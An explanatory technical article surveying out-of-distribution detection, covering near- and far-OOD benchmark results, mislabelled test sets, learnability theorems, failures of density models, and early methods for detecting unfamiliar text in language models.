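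Most detectors lost more than 0.10 AUROC on the near-OOD sets. Maximum softmax probability fell from 0.76 to 0.61 on near-OOD and from 0.85 to 0.72 on far-OOD. *Likelihood-Aware Semantic Alignment for Full-Spectrum Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Lu, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) reports that ASH fell from 0.78 to 0.61 on near-OOD. At 0.61, a detector can barely distinguish a new kind of animal from a blurred picture of a known one.

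Whether a detector is wrong to flag a blurred picture of a dog depends on why the operator wants alarms. Zhang and colleagues call it a mistake, partly because a system that refuses every blurred picture loses its ability to generalise. But their classifier's accuracy fell from 76% on the ordinary pictures to 54% on the wider mixture, so it got many of the altered pictures wrong. An operator who wants to catch errors would want some of the altered pictures flagged, and one who wants to know when the system has left its tested regime would want nearly all of them flagged. AUROC on the full-spectrum test treats all of these flags as mistakes.

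Training on distorted pictures also improves the full-spectrum scores. Zhang and colleagues suggest that it teaches the network to rely more on what makes a dog a dog and less on incidental patterns that novel pictures may share. But it also makes the network less sensitive to changes in appearance, so it probably hurts detectors meant to notice a new camera or a new hospital's scanner. Li and colleagues similarly point out that engineers design image classifiers so that harmless changes don't affect their predictions, which makes those predictions a poor signal that such a change has occurred.

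Later work has recovered some of the lost performance. Lu, Zhu and colleagues adapted CLIP by learning captions for the familiar categories and extra captions for unfamiliar content. Their method scored 0.78 on the near-OOD part of the ImageNet-1K full-spectrum test, compared with 0.58 for CLIP with plain captions. They also argue that far-OOD scores generally overstate how well detectors work, because far-OOD images differ from familiar ones in appearance as well as content, and a detector can tell them apart by appearance alone.

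Dai, Chen and Yu (2026), in *Mitigating Simplicity Bias in OOD Detection through Object Co-occurrence Analysis*, still treat the full-spectrum test as hard and report gains of about 0.035 in AUROC over an earlier detector. They blame part of the difficulty on classifiers that fix on whatever is easiest to recognise. In their example, an ordinary classifier trained on dogs but not sharks gives a confidence of 53% for a picture of a dog and a shark in the sea, because it responds only to the dog. Their method splits a picture into parts, labels each part, and checks whether the combination of labels occurred in training. In the example, this lowers the confidence to 21%. In one test, 68% of far-OOD pictures produced a combination absent from the training data. Near-OOD pictures more often produced a combination found there, since their parts look like parts of familiar things.

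### Test sets with the wrong pictures in them

Benchmark scores depend on images being correctly labelled "familiar" or "novel", and both labels have turned out to contain errors. Zhang and colleagues removed 1,203 pictures from one of the novel sets for CIFAR-10 and 1,305 from another because they showed familiar categories. They also left out two collections that Liang and colleagues had used, because obvious artefacts in the images made detection trivial.

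The novel sets for ImageNet have the same problem. Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues (2026), in *Fi-ImageNet-1k*, tested detectors on eleven of them in full and note that they contain pictures of ImageNet categories. Correctly accepting such a picture counts as a miss. When they pooled cleaned samples from the eleven sets, the best detector missed 12% of the novel pictures at a 5% false alarm rate. On the uncleaned sets, the lowest miss rate for each ranged from 1% to 48%.

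Test sets of familiar images can also contain unfamiliar ones. ImageNet's 50,000 validation pictures are the usual standard for "familiar", but a team that relabelled them all could not assign 2,597 to any of the thousand categories. Rozumnyi and colleagues gave these to trained annotators, who could consult a language model's description, a reverse image search and the most similar ImageNet categories. The annotators found that 655 showed something definite from outside the thousand categories, such as a Denison barb, a freshwater fish that ImageNet had labelled an electric ray. Another 962 did show an ImageNet category. The annotators could not settle the remaining 980, more than a third of the total, so there is no clear right answer for a detector on those pictures.

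The 655 pictures became a new test set. They come from the same source as the familiar pictures, so a detector cannot rely on a difference in photographic style. Rozumnyi and colleagues paired EVA02-L, a strong classifier, with 21 detectors and reported the best one for each test set. Some of their results follow, given as miss rates at a 5% false alarm rate. Mahalanobis++ is the Mahalanobis distance computed after scaling each picture's features to length 1.

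| Novel pictures | Number | Best detector | Miss rate | Highest AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plants (iNaturalist) | 10,000 | ViM | 1.2% | 0.998 |
| Assorted objects (OpenImage-O) | 17,632 | Mahalanobis++ | 5.8% | 0.988 |
| NINCO | 5,879 | Mahalanobis++ | 16.9% | 0.967 |
| Textures | 5,640 | Mahalanobis++ | 21.2% | 0.941 |
| SSB-hard | 49,000 | ViM | 33.1% | 0.927 |
| Fi-ImageNet-1k | 655 | Mahalanobis++ | 65.0% | 0.842 |

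Detectors have improved since 2023, and plants are now nearly a solved case. But the table overstates how well they would do in practice, because it shows the best of 21 detectors for each test set, and nobody can make that choice before the novel inputs arrive. Seven different detectors had the lowest miss rate on at least one of the study's fifteen test sets. The table also understates how hard SSB-hard is for a classifier that has never seen its categories. EVA02-L had trained on ImageNet-21K, the larger version of ImageNet that SSB-hard comes from, before its final training on ImageNet-1K.

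The 65% miss rate is extreme for a different reason. People had already mistaken all 655 pictures for an ImageNet category. With that many pictures, the figure is accurate to about four percentage points. It probably overstates the miss rate on near-OOD pictures as a whole, but it is a fair estimate for close lookalikes. A much larger network, with 6.7 billion parameters, did no better than 64.4%.

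### What a classifier has no reason to learn

Better scoring rules have brought only modest gains on near-OOD pictures. Li and colleagues argue that this is because the scores don't measure what an operator wants to know, which is whether a picture came from somewhere other than the reference set. Feature-based scores measure how far a picture's features lie from those of the training pictures, and scores based on the output layer measure how unsure the classifier is about which of its categories to choose. In their view, training on familiar categories alone cannot provide the information needed to tell where a picture came from, as their example of the aeroplane labelled a cat suggests.

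Li and colleagues demonstrated an extreme case of this problem in a small experiment. They trained a network on only the aeroplanes, cats and trucks in CIFAR-10, and it labelled 95% of test pictures correctly. They then gave it pictures of dogs. The network had learned to tell cats from machines, and dogs differ from machines in most of the same ways, so the dogs' features almost exactly overlapped the cats' features. The Mahalanobis distance separated dogs from the familiar pictures with an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than the 0.5 expected from guessing.

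A network with three categories needs few features, so we can infer little from this result about networks with more categories. To study these, Li and colleagues used four networks trained on ImageNet-1K and three sets of novel pictures: textures, plants and ImageNet-OOD, which contains ImageNet-21K categories that don't overlap with the 1,000 in ImageNet-1K. For each combination, they trained an "oracle", a linear classifier that uses the network's features to tell familiar pictures from novel ones, and tested it on held-out pictures. The oracle learns from labelled novel pictures, which a real detector never gets, so its performance is an estimate of the best any detector could do with those features.

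On the harder sets, even the oracle could not cleanly separate familiar images from novel ones. Li and colleagues call the shortfall, 1 minus the oracle's AUROC, irreducible error. That name is a little strong, because the oracle is a linear classifier, which can only draw a flat boundary through the feature space, and a more flexible classifier might find differences it misses. But a detector with no novel examples to learn from is unlikely to find them.

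The rest of the error comes from using the wrong parts of the features. Li and colleagues pooled the familiar and novel features and applied principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of points varies most. They then computed the Mahalanobis distance using only the top 32, 64, 128 or 256 directions, whichever gave the highest AUROC. This raised the AUROC by more than 0.10 on average. For the two transformers in the test, it closed nearly all of the gap between the Mahalanobis distance and the oracle. So the features often contain the information needed to spot a novel picture, but an ordinary detector also uses irrelevant directions that obscure it.

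Knowing which directions matter requires knowing what the novel pictures will be. The 32 directions that worked best for ImageNet-OOD made the same detector worse at catching textures and plants. The relative Mahalanobis distance and ViM are both meant to pick out useful directions from familiar data alone. In the OpenOOD table, the relative version scores 0.77 on ImageNet near-OOD pictures, against 0.55 for the plain one. Those scores come from a ResNet, an older type of network, and Li and colleagues also found gains for ResNets. But for transformers on ImageNet-OOD, both methods did worse than the plain distance or only negligibly better.

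### Doubt about the label is not doubt about the source

Scores from the output layer inherit all of these limits and also fail in two ways of their own.

Many ImageNet photographs are ambiguous because they show several of the thousand categories at once. More than one label is then correct, and the classifier spreads its probability among them. Li and colleagues tested how well output scores separate ImageNet photographs that human annotators had given several labels from ImageNet-OOD. The AUROC was only about 0.6, even though all the multi-label photographs came from the reference distribution.

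A classifier can also mistake a novel picture for a clear example of a class it knows. Li and colleagues trained a small network on the cars and trucks in CIFAR-10, and it labelled dogs as trucks with the same confidence as it labelled real trucks. Larger classifiers trained on ImageNet-1K were also often very confident about pictures of striped textures, and every output score tested on those pictures did about as well as chance at detecting them. Textures count as far-OOD, so a detector can do well on average on a far-OOD set and still miss a whole kind of input.

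Li and colleagues also measured miss rates for 14 networks on ImageNet-OOD, textures and plants. At a 5% false alarm rate, maximum softmax probability missed 66.5% of the novel pictures on average. Maximum logit, energy and prediction entropy all missed more than 60%. The smallest network, ResNet-18, missed 71% to 83% depending on the dataset, and the largest, DINOv2 ViT-G/14, missed 45% to 56%.

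The same thing happens with text. Li and colleagues tested BART, a language model trained on the Multi-NLI dataset to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. It was right on 96.3% of familiar test pairs. They then tested it on pairs written about image captions (SNLI) and pairs adapted from questions about Wikipedia articles (QNLI). Detectors using BART's output scores missed 95% to 96% of the caption pairs and 83% to 88% of the Wikipedia pairs. The caption result is less worrying because SNLI uses the same three labels as Multi-NLI, so BART may well have classified many of those pairs correctly. It is still a failure for anyone who wants to know that the text now comes from a different source.

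### Density models fail differently

Density models do not depend on a classifier, so they avoid Li and colleagues' main objection. But in 2018 and 2019, several groups found that these models could rate pictures from an unfamiliar dataset as more probable than pictures from their training data, even though they modelled the training data well. The best known of these papers is Nalisnick and colleagues' *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* Li and colleagues attributed the problem to the built-in tendencies of the models in question, normalizing flows, which turn a picture step by step into simple random noise. These models mainly capture how neighbouring pixels relate and capture much less of what the picture shows.

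A model that fits its training data better does not always make a better detector either. Li and colleagues trained normalizing flows of several sizes on photographs of celebrities' faces and used them to detect CIFAR-10 pictures, which show animals and vehicles. The flows that fitted the faces worst were poor detectors, but past a certain point, detection got worse as the fit improved. They also tested the Mahalanobis distance, which uses Gaussian clouds as a density model of a network's features, on a ResNet trained on ImageNet-1K. They gradually replaced the measured covariance matrix with one that treats every direction alike. At every step, the clouds fitted the familiar features less well, but detection of ImageNet-OOD improved.

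The problem persists with newer generative models. Li and colleagues used a diffusion model, a type that learns to turn noise into pictures, trained on ImageNet-1K. They scored each picture by how badly the model removed noise added to it. The score worked reasonably well on plants but failed completely on textures. The model often rebuilt noisy textures accurately although it had never trained on them. This undercuts the assumption that a model will rebuild unfamiliar inputs badly, which detectors that work by rebuilding an input rely on.

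### Repairs and their costs

Combining a feature-based score with an output-based score should help if the two fail on different pictures. To test this, Li and colleagues put the Mahalanobis distance and the maximum softmax probability on a common scale and added them. The sum beat either score alone for some networks on textures, but showed no clear advantage on plants or ImageNet-OOD. ViM, a more elaborate combination, was not consistently better either. Both scores are wrong when a novel picture has the same features as a familiar one.

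Outlier exposure, which trains the classifier to be uncertain on sample outliers, improves detection. Li and colleagues trained one ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 normally and another with added outliers from 597 ImageNet categories. The second was better at detecting most of the novel sets, but not handwritten digits, which look nothing like the outliers. It was also more than 10% less accurate than the first on pictures of the familiar categories that came from other sources or were damaged by noise, blur and the like. Li and colleagues also report a significant loss of accuracy on ordinary test pictures, but Zhang and colleagues, using the same reference set and outliers, measured a drop from 95.1% to 94.6%. The loss on ordinary pictures therefore looks small, and accuracy falls mainly on altered pictures, which a deployed classifier will receive all the time.

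Bigger networks trained on more varied data have better features. Li and colleagues compared twelve networks, up to DINOv2, which was trained on internet-scale data. Even DINOv2 left an irreducible error of more than 0.05 in AUROC on ImageNet-OOD. The best of six real detectors stayed well below the oracle at every network size, and choosing the right directions in advance recovered much of the difference. They conclude that increasing scale reduces the error slowly and does not remove its cause.

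### What still works

These scores do measure the wrong thing, but they may still be useful. A thermometer doesn't measure infection either, but doctors use it because fever and infection often occur together. The correlation between an input's distance from the training features and whether it comes from outside the training distribution has to be measured, and it depends on the kind of novelty.

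Detectors work well on plainly different pictures. The best scores are 0.96 for ASH in the 2023 benchmark and 0.998 for plants in 2026. A developer who worries that a camera will fail, or that users will upload the wrong kind of picture altogether, can expect to catch most cases. However, Li and colleagues' striped textures show that a picture that looks plainly different to people may not look different in a classifier's features.

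Pre-training on varied data also helps with near-OOD images, as Li and colleagues accept. Zhang and colleagues compared a classifier trained on ImageNet in the usual way with one that used features from DINOv2, which learns from a large set of unlabelled images. The DINOv2 version detected OOD images better in every comparison, for both near- and far-OOD images and in both standard and full-spectrum tests. CLIP with plain captions was much better on far-OOD images but gave no clear result on near-OOD ones.

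Some of the benefit comes from pre-training on the same things that the benchmark treats as novel. Li and colleagues examined 54 networks and found that detection improved almost linearly with ImageNet accuracy up to about 75%. Above that, networks pre-trained on ImageNet-21K, the collection from which ImageNet-OOD takes its pictures, were much better at detecting ImageNet-OOD images than other networks with nearly the same accuracy. Such pre-training helps a developer whose novel inputs will be ordinary objects, because billions of pre-training pictures will include most of them. The result is much weaker evidence about detecting kinds of input that nobody had collected.

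Developers can also train for the kinds of outlier they expect. In the OpenOOD results for CIFAR-100, outlier exposure had the best near-OOD score of any method, 0.88, against 0.80 for maximum softmax probability without outliers. *AOE* (2026) shows that this 0.88 is the average of 0.999 on Tiny ImageNet and 0.77 on CIFAR-10. The training outliers and Tiny ImageNet both come from ImageNet, though from different categories, so the network may have learned partly to recognise ImageNet's style of picture. On the four far-OOD sets, outlier exposure scored between 0.78 and 0.84. The method works very well when developers correctly guess which outliers will appear, and Zhang and colleagues found it useful mainly in that case.

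With a vision-language model, a developer can guess in words what unfamiliar inputs will show. Rozumnyi and colleagues asked a language model for 20 close relatives of each of ImageNet's thousand categories, which gave about 19,600 names outside those categories. They then scored each picture by how its similarity was divided between the ImageNet names and the new ones. With the best vision-language model they tried, the miss rate on their 655 pictures fell from 72% to 51%. When they replaced the guesses with the correct names of the objects in the pictures, it fell to 6%. The model could tell a Denison barb from an electric ray, for example, if "Denison barb" was on the list.

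## Can any detector be guaranteed to work?

A benchmark result covers only the novel inputs in the benchmark, but a guarantee would also have to cover those that nobody has collected. Whether a guarantee is possible depends on how much the developer can assume about those uncollected inputs in advance.

Fang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, set the problem up as follows. A learner is any procedure that turns examples into a detector. It receives n independent samples from a familiar distribution and returns a rule that accepts or flags each input. The rule then faces a mixture in which a share π of the inputs comes from a novel distribution, and the learner has received no samples from that one. Leaving aside errors in classifying the familiar inputs, the rule's risk is its overall share of mistakes. If F is the false alarm rate and M the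 miss rate,

risk = (1 − π)F + πM.

The developer's prior knowledge is represented by a collection of possible pairs of distributions, one familiar and one novel. Detection is learnable over the collection if there is a single learner whose average risk on every pair approaches the lowest risk its rules allow as n grows.

The question predates the term "out-of-distribution detection". *Surprises in Proper Positive-Only Learning* (Ben-David, Mansouri and colleagues, 2026) treats detection as a case of learning from positive examples alone, a problem that goes back to Natarajan's work in 1987. The paper also quotes a 1984 remark by Leslie Valiant, who founded this branch of learning theory. He thought it reasonable to discuss how the attributes of elephants are distributed, but was less keen to do the same for non-elephants.

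### When familiar and novel inputs overlap

In the single-number example from Li and colleagues, familiar inputs follow the bell curve N(0, 1), with centre 0 and standard deviation 1, and novel ones follow N(2, 1). The curves overlap, so every rule makes some mistakes. The best rule flags everything above a cut-off that depends on π, the share of inputs that are novel. If half of all inputs are novel, the cut-off is 1 and the risk is 0.16. If one input in a hundred is novel, the cut-off is about 3.3, and the best rule misses 90% of the novel inputs because a lower cut-off would add more false alarms than detections.

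The learner receives a sample from N(0, 1) in both cases, so it cannot determine from its data which cut-off to return. Fang and colleagues prove more generally that detection is not learnable over the collection of all possible pairs for any set of rules that contains at least two different ways of flagging inputs. Ordinary classification, by contrast, is learnable for every distribution if the rules have a finite VC dimension, which is the largest number of inputs that the rules can label in every possible way.

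### When they do not overlap

If familiar and novel inputs occupy separate regions, a perfect detector exists, but a learner is not guaranteed to find it from familiar samples. Fang and colleagues showed in 2022 that learners restricted to rules of finite VC dimension fail in general. In *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, Garov and Chaudhuri (2025) showed that learners without that restriction also fail, no matter which rules they use or how many samples they draw.

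The argument needs only inputs on a line. Suppose the familiar inputs are either spread evenly between 0 and 1, or spread in nearly the same way but with a gap 0.00001 wide, and all the novel inputs fall on one point inside the gap. A sample of 1,000 inputs from the first source would include one from that stretch only about 1% of the time, so samples from the two cases nearly always look alike. If the learner accepts the point as familiar, it misses every novel input in the second case. If it flags the point as a precaution, it must also flag every other point where a gap might be, which is almost everywhere, so it flags most familiar inputs. A larger sample doesn't solve the problem, because the gap could be narrower still.

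Garov and Chaudhuri calculate that no learner can keep its average risk below π(1 − π) on all such pairs, where π is the fraction of inputs that are novel. If one input in ten is novel, this lower bound is 0.09, and a rule that accepts everything has a risk of 0.10.

They also prove a "no free lunch" theorem, named after the classical result that no learner does well on every problem. Take 3N inputs and let chance pick 2N of them as familiar and N as novel. The learner draws N familiar samples, so it has met at most N of the familiar inputs. The rest include all N novel inputs and at least N familiar ones, and the data contain nothing to separate them. If the rule accepts them all, it misses every novel input and its risk is π. If it flags them all, it flags at least half of the familiar inputs and its risk is at least (1 − π)/2. Mixing the two policies does no better than the better of them,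 so the floor is

min{π, (1 − π)/2}.

When a third or fewer of the inputs are novel, no learner can guarantee a lower error rate than accepting every input, which gives an error rate of π, the fraction of inputs that are novel.

The theorem applies whenever the collection of pairs can divide arbitrarily large sets of inputs into familiar and novel in every possible way, and places no limits on the probabilities within each region. Under those conditions, no sample size fixed in advance can guarantee that a detector will work. A developer who wants such a guarantee has to exclude some of the divisions beforehand.

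### Assumptions that make detection possible

Garov and Chaudhuri distinguish two kinds of success. Under uniform learnability, a developer can calculate in advance how many samples will suffice for every pair in the collection. Under non-uniform learnability, the learner always reaches its target eventually, but the number of samples it needs depends on the familiar distribution, which the developer doesn't know.

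Their learner considers every pair in the collection that could have produced the sample, and it accepts an input only if none of those pairs allows that input to be novel. This rule never misses a novel input, but it can raise false alarms, and the assumptions determine whether these disappear as the sample grows.

| Assumption, in addition to no overlap | Does some learner eventually succeed? | Can the developer fix a sample size in advance? |
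|---|---|---|
| None | No | No |
| A gap wider than a known distance τ | Yes | Only if the familiar region has a known maximum width |
| A smooth density, familiar or novel, with a known limit on how fast it changes | Yes | Only if the familiar region has a known maximum width |
| A convex familiar region | Only if each input is a single number | Only if each input is a single number |
| A convex familiar region and a familiar distribution that has a density | Yes | Not in general for inputs with two or more features |

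If there is a gap, meaning that every novel input lies more than τ from the familiar region, then any input within τ of a familiar sample is safe to accept. This rule is the nearest-neighbour detector with k = 1, except that the threshold comes from the assumed gap instead of a target false alarm rate. Fang and colleagues also find that Sun and colleagues' nearest-neighbour method converges on the best possible rule when there is a gap, the inputs lie in a closed and bounded region, and the familiar categories are learnable.

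A smooth novel density has much the same effect as a gap. If the density is zero throughout the familiar region and can rise only slowly outside it, few novel inputs lie close to familiar ones. A convex region contains the straight line between any two of its points, so if the familiar region is convex, the learner can accept everything that lies between its samples. This rule fails if nearly all the familiar inputs lie on the rim of a disc. The shape formed by joining the samples touches the rim only at the samples, so the rule flags almost every later input. Requiring the familiar inputs to have a density excludes this case, because a rim has no area.

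The required sample size may be calculable but too large to collect. In the proof for the gap, Garov and Chaudhuri divide the familiar region into fewer than (2√n · R/τ)ⁿ small cubes, where n is now the number of features and R the maximum width of the region. They require enough samples to reach every cube that holds a noticeable share of the familiar inputs. If the region is ten times as wide as the gap, the limit is 800 cubes for two features and about 10¹⁸ for ten, and image classifiers have hundreds of features. The calculation gives a sufficient number of samples, though, and data that fill only a few of the cubes need far fewer. That is presumably why nearest-neighbour detectors can work with 50,000 training pictures.

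Stronger assumptions can greatly reduce the number. Ben-David and colleagues restate a known result that learners given only positive examples, and allowed to return any rule, succeed exactly when the intersections of the assumed rules have a finite VC dimension. Rules that draw one straight line across a plane fail this test, because their intersections include polygons with any number of sides. Rules that set a minimum and a maximum for each measurement define boxes, and they pass because the intersection of two boxes is always another box. In that case, the learner returns the smallest box that contains its samples.

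With ten measurements, a box has 20 faces, and a standard calculation shows that about 2,400 familiar samples give 95% confidence that the learned box flags no more than 5% of familiar inputs, while the box never accepts a novel input. An engineer who knows that normal operation keeps each sensor between two limits can use this result without knowing what those limits are.

### Do pictures and text meet the conditions?

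Garov and Chaudhuri consider a gap between novel and familiar inputs plausible when the two differ in category or style, or after a suitably trained network has converted them into features. Fang and colleagues also distinguish cases with a gap from cases with overlap. They prove that far-OOD detection is learnable with suitable rules. They suspect that near-OOD detection often isn't, because some near-OOD inputs overlap the familiar ones, but they leave that question open.

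The image measurements fit this division. Detectors catch nearly all of the plant pictures, but in Li and colleagues' small network, the features of dogs almost exactly covered those of cats. A gap is also hard to verify, because the learner needs τ before any novel input arrives and cannot determine it from familiar data alone.

The other conditions are harder to defend for pictures. The region of ordinary photographs is not convex, since the midpoint between two photographs is a double exposure. Smoothness holds for common textbook distributions, including the Gaussian, but it is hard to check for features with hundreds of dimensions.

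Fang and colleagues prove that, for standard neural networks of sufficient size, detection over all non-overlapping pairs of in-distribution and out-of-distribution data is learnable if and only if the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital pictures meet this condition. A CIFAR-10 picture consists of 3,072 values with 256 levels each, so there are about 10⁷³⁹⁸ possible pictures. But a learner can meet this guarantee by accepting only the exact pictures it has already received, and it would then flag nearly every new photograph until it had been running for an impractically long time.

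Text of limited length is also finite, and the same objection applies. Any two different texts are separated by a gap of at least one word, but that gap is useless because adding "not" to an instruction can reverse its meaning. A detector that relied on a gap of less than one word could accept only texts identical to its examples. A useful gap would have to exist in a network's features, so it would depend on what the network learned.

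### Why a perfect density model does not settle the matter

Modelling the familiar distribution precisely and flagging improbable inputs does not avoid these assumptions. Nalisnick and colleagues found that generative models often fail when used this way, and *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection* (Le Lan and Dinh, 2020) shows that even a flawless model can fail in the same way.

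In Li and colleagues' example, a perfect model of the familiar curve did worse than the best possible score. With the density score, a novel input Y scores higher than a familiar input X when |Y| > |X|, which happens when Y − X and Y + X have the same sign. These two quantities are independent and normally distributed with mean 2 and variance 2, so each is positive with probability 0.921. Both are positive with probability 0.849 and both are negative with probability 0.006, so the AUROC is 0.849 + 0.006 = 0.855.

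A developer who also knew the novel curve could score each input by the likelihood ratio,

p_new(x) / p(x) = exp(2x − 2).

The ratio rises steadily with x, so a novel input Y scores higher than a familiar input X whenever Y > X, and the AUROC is 0.921. At a 5% false alarm rate, the ratio misses 36% of novel inputs and the density score misses 48%.

The density score is a reasonable choice when the source of novel inputs is unknown. If novel inputs are equally likely to follow N(2, 1) or N(−2, 1), the likelihood ratio and the density score both rank inputs by their distance from 0, so both reach the best possible AUROC, 0.855. Against either source alone, the best possible AUROC is 0.921. Fang and colleagues show that detection isn't learnable, as measured by AUROC, when the best AUROC against a mixture of novel sources is lower than the average of the best AUROCs against each source.

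Knowing the familiar distribution also doesn't determine which 5% of it to flag. The table shows the recall of three rules with the same 5% false alarm rate against three novel sources. The last source is a narrow curve centred on 0 with a standard deviation of 0.1.

| Inputs the rule flags | Novel: N(2, 1) | Novel: N(−2, 1) | Novel: narrow curve at 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beyond 1.96 on either side | 52% | 52% | 0% |
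| Above 1.645 | 64% | 0% | 0% |
| Within 0.063 of 0 | 0.7% | 0.7% | 47% |

No detector can be guaranteed to beat random flagging on every novel source. If a detector flags 5% of familiar inputs on average, there must be some inputs that it flags at most 5% of the time. If a novel source produces only those inputs, the detector flags them no more often than it would by flagging 5% of all inputs at random.

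Le Lan and Dinh's main objection takes Li and colleagues' point about units of measurement to its extreme. They replace each x with z, the share of familiar inputs below x (the cumulative distribution function of the familiar curve). The change loses no information, because each z corresponds to exactly one x. But the familiar inputs are now spread evenly between 0 and 1, so they all have the same density.

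| x | Density of x | z | Density of z | Likelihood ratio, using x or z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0.054 | 0.023 | 1 | 0.0025 |
| 0 | 0.399 | 0.500 | 1 | 0.135 |
| 2 | 0.054 | 0.977 | 1 | 7.39 |

In general, changing the description divides the density at each point by the local stretching. Here the stretching equals the density, so the new density is 1 everywhere, and the density score's AUROC falls to 0.5. The likelihood ratio doesn't change, because the same stretching divides both of its densities.

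Le Lan and Dinh prove that a suitable way of representing the inputs can rank them by density in practically any order. For inputs with at least two features, a change of representation can even swap the densities of a normal input and an outlier without changing the overall distribution. Training a network to map familiar inputs to a standard Gaussian distribution therefore doesn't fix the problem.

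Le Lan and Dinh acknowledge that nobody describes photographs in order to confuse a detector. But camera settings, image processing and resizing change the description, and engineers choose them for other reasons. Le Lan and Dinh construct a picture in which nearly all pixels are close to black, about one in a thousand is white, and one in ten thousand is a dark grey just outside the black range. The white pixels stand out to the eye. But the black pixels are spread over a thousand times as many shades, so black and white have the same density, and a density-based detector flags only the grey.

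*Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* (2019) proposes flagging inputs whose density is unusually high as well as those whose density is unusually low, because in high dimensions the most probable single point can be quite unlike a usual sample. This test can catch some novel inputs that lie where the density of familiar inputs is highest, but it also depends on how the inputs are described. If the description gives all familiar inputs the same density, the test accepts everything.

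Lily Zhang, Mark Goldstein and Rajesh Ranganath argued in 2021 that density-based detectors fail because of estimation error. If the familiar and novel inputs don't overlap, a perfect model gives every novel input a density of zero, and that density stays zero however the inputs are described. Le Lan and Dinh reply that even the slightest random noise in either set of pictures makes the two overlap. The disagreement matters less in practice than it seems, because even without overlap a developer would need a model that is exact at the edges of the familiar region, and Garov and Chaudhuri's narrow gaps show that no finite sample can guarantee one.

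The proof about changing descriptions doesn't carry over directly to text, because text consists of separate symbols. But Le Lan and Dinh point out that the probability of a text still depends on arbitrary choices, such as how a language model splits words into pieces.

They recommend likelihood ratios, which require the developer to state a background distribution, an explicit guess about how novel inputs are distributed. The relative Mahalanobis distance already does something similar, using "pictures in general" as its background.

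### Detectors for stated kinds of novelty

Fang and colleagues conclude that nobody should expect a universal detector and that different situations need different algorithms. They also give a result that is more useful to a developer who can narrow the possibilities. If the inputs are bounded and the familiar distribution is one of a finite number of candidates, detection is learnable exactly when each candidate has a single rule that is close to the best against every novel distribution that might accompany it. A list of expected novel distributions can meet this condition. For instance, if none of them overlaps the familiar region, one rule that accepts that region and flags everything else is best against all of them.

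The theorems also concern the worst pair in a collection. Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that detectors do better in practice because nobody picks benchmarks to defeat them, and that an average-case theory might give more positive results. That hope is reasonable when novelty is accidental, as with a new camera, but not when people search for inputs that a detector will accept.

They also propose letting the detector learn from unlabelled inputs after deployment. That can help in some cases, but *Self-Poisoning in Adaptive Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) proves a limit. Suppose a detector flags the 5% of familiar inputs with the highest novelty scores, and the share of all inputs above its threshold then rises to 9.75%. The familiar inputs may have drifted harmlessly towards higher scores, or 5% of the inputs may now be novel, with scores distributed just like those of the familiar inputs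 above the threshold. The unlabelled scores are identical in the two cases, so any procedure that relies on them must choose its threshold in the same way for both. Raising the threshold to bring the flagged share back to 5% corrects the false alarms in the first case, but in the second it reduces the share of novel inputs caught from 100% to 51%. A person able to recognise novel inputs could quickly tell the cases apart by labelling some of the inputs above the old threshold. In the second case about half of these are novel, so checking a dozen would almost certainly turn one up.

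## How reliable are detectors on text and large language models?

Text detectors are good at flagging an obvious change of subject or genre. They are much less reliable when the subject stays the same and only the request changes, and evidence on whether they catch harmful prompts is mixed.

Most image detectors assume a classifier with a fixed list of categories and inputs of a fixed size. A language model has neither, because it processes and generates text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Almost any sequence can be an answer, so there is no single top probability and no set of category centres. Longer texts are also less probable simply because they have more tokens to predict, so a text of 400 tokens is far less probable than one of 40. The network produces one list of features per token, so a detector has to condense a varying number of lists into one score.

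### What counts as familiar text?

Large language models are trained on so much of the web that almost no subject is new to them. Shaheen and Mendelson (2026), in *Domain Restriction via Multi SAE Layer Transitions*, say that such broad training has blurred the line between familiar and unfamiliar inputs. Hofmann, Huber and colleagues (2026), in *AP-OOD*, list three practical obstacles: companies keep their training data secret, outliers are hard to find when the familiar data are so broad, and a model trained in several phases has no single training distribution.

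Most researchers avoid the problem by choosing a narrow reference set, such as the BBC articles on which they fine-tuned a summarizer. They then measure how well a detector flags text from outside that set, though that text may well have been in the model's pre-training data.

Hofmann and colleagues also ran one test with a broad reference set, the Pile, a large public collection of text for training language models. They gave text from five other sources to Pythia-160M, a small model trained on the Pile. At a 5% false alarm rate, their detector missed 1.5% of Twitter posts, 57% of clinical notes and 91% of companies' annual reports. The average miss rate was 56%. Some of these misses may not be errors, because the Pile may contain a good deal of text like annual reports.

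### Perplexity as a novelty score

The obvious score for a language model is perplexity, which measures how poorly the model predicts a text. If the text has T tokens and the model gave the t-th token probability p_t, then

perplexity = exp(−(1/T) · Σ_t log p_t).

A model that gives every token a probability of 1/4 has a perplexity of 4, whatever the length of the text. Perplexity serves the same purpose for a language model as the top softmax probability does for a classifier, and the hope is that unfamiliar inputs will make the model less sure of what it writes.

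Ren, Luo and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Selective Generation for Conditional Language Models*, tested perplexity as a detector on a summarizer fine-tuned on BBC news articles. They measured the perplexity of its summaries of CNN and Daily Mail articles, articles from 38 other publishers, Reddit stories, and chat conversations. On the CNN and Daily Mail articles the AUROC was 0.424, which is worse than guessing. The summarizer's output typically had lower perplexity on these articles than on the BBC articles it had trained on.

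A summarizer's confidence in its summary doesn't always reflect how familiar the article is. Ren and colleagues found that the summarizer often responded to a CNN article with "All images are copyrighted". A stock phrase like this can be easy to predict. To use invented numbers, if each of its tokens has a probability of 0.9, its perplexity is 1.1, whereas a good summary whose tokens each have a probability of 0.5 has a perplexity of 2. Hofmann and colleagues point out that an article has many acceptable summaries, so a model spreads its probability over several wordings even when the article is familiar.

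### Averaged embeddings

Ren and colleagues proposed using the model's features instead. Their summarizer has an encoder, which reads the article, and a decoder, which writes the summary. They averaged the encoder's final features over the article's tokens to get an input embedding, and the decoder's over the summary's tokens to get an output embedding. A text of any length then becomes a single point, so the Mahalanobis distance used in the image detectors can be applied.

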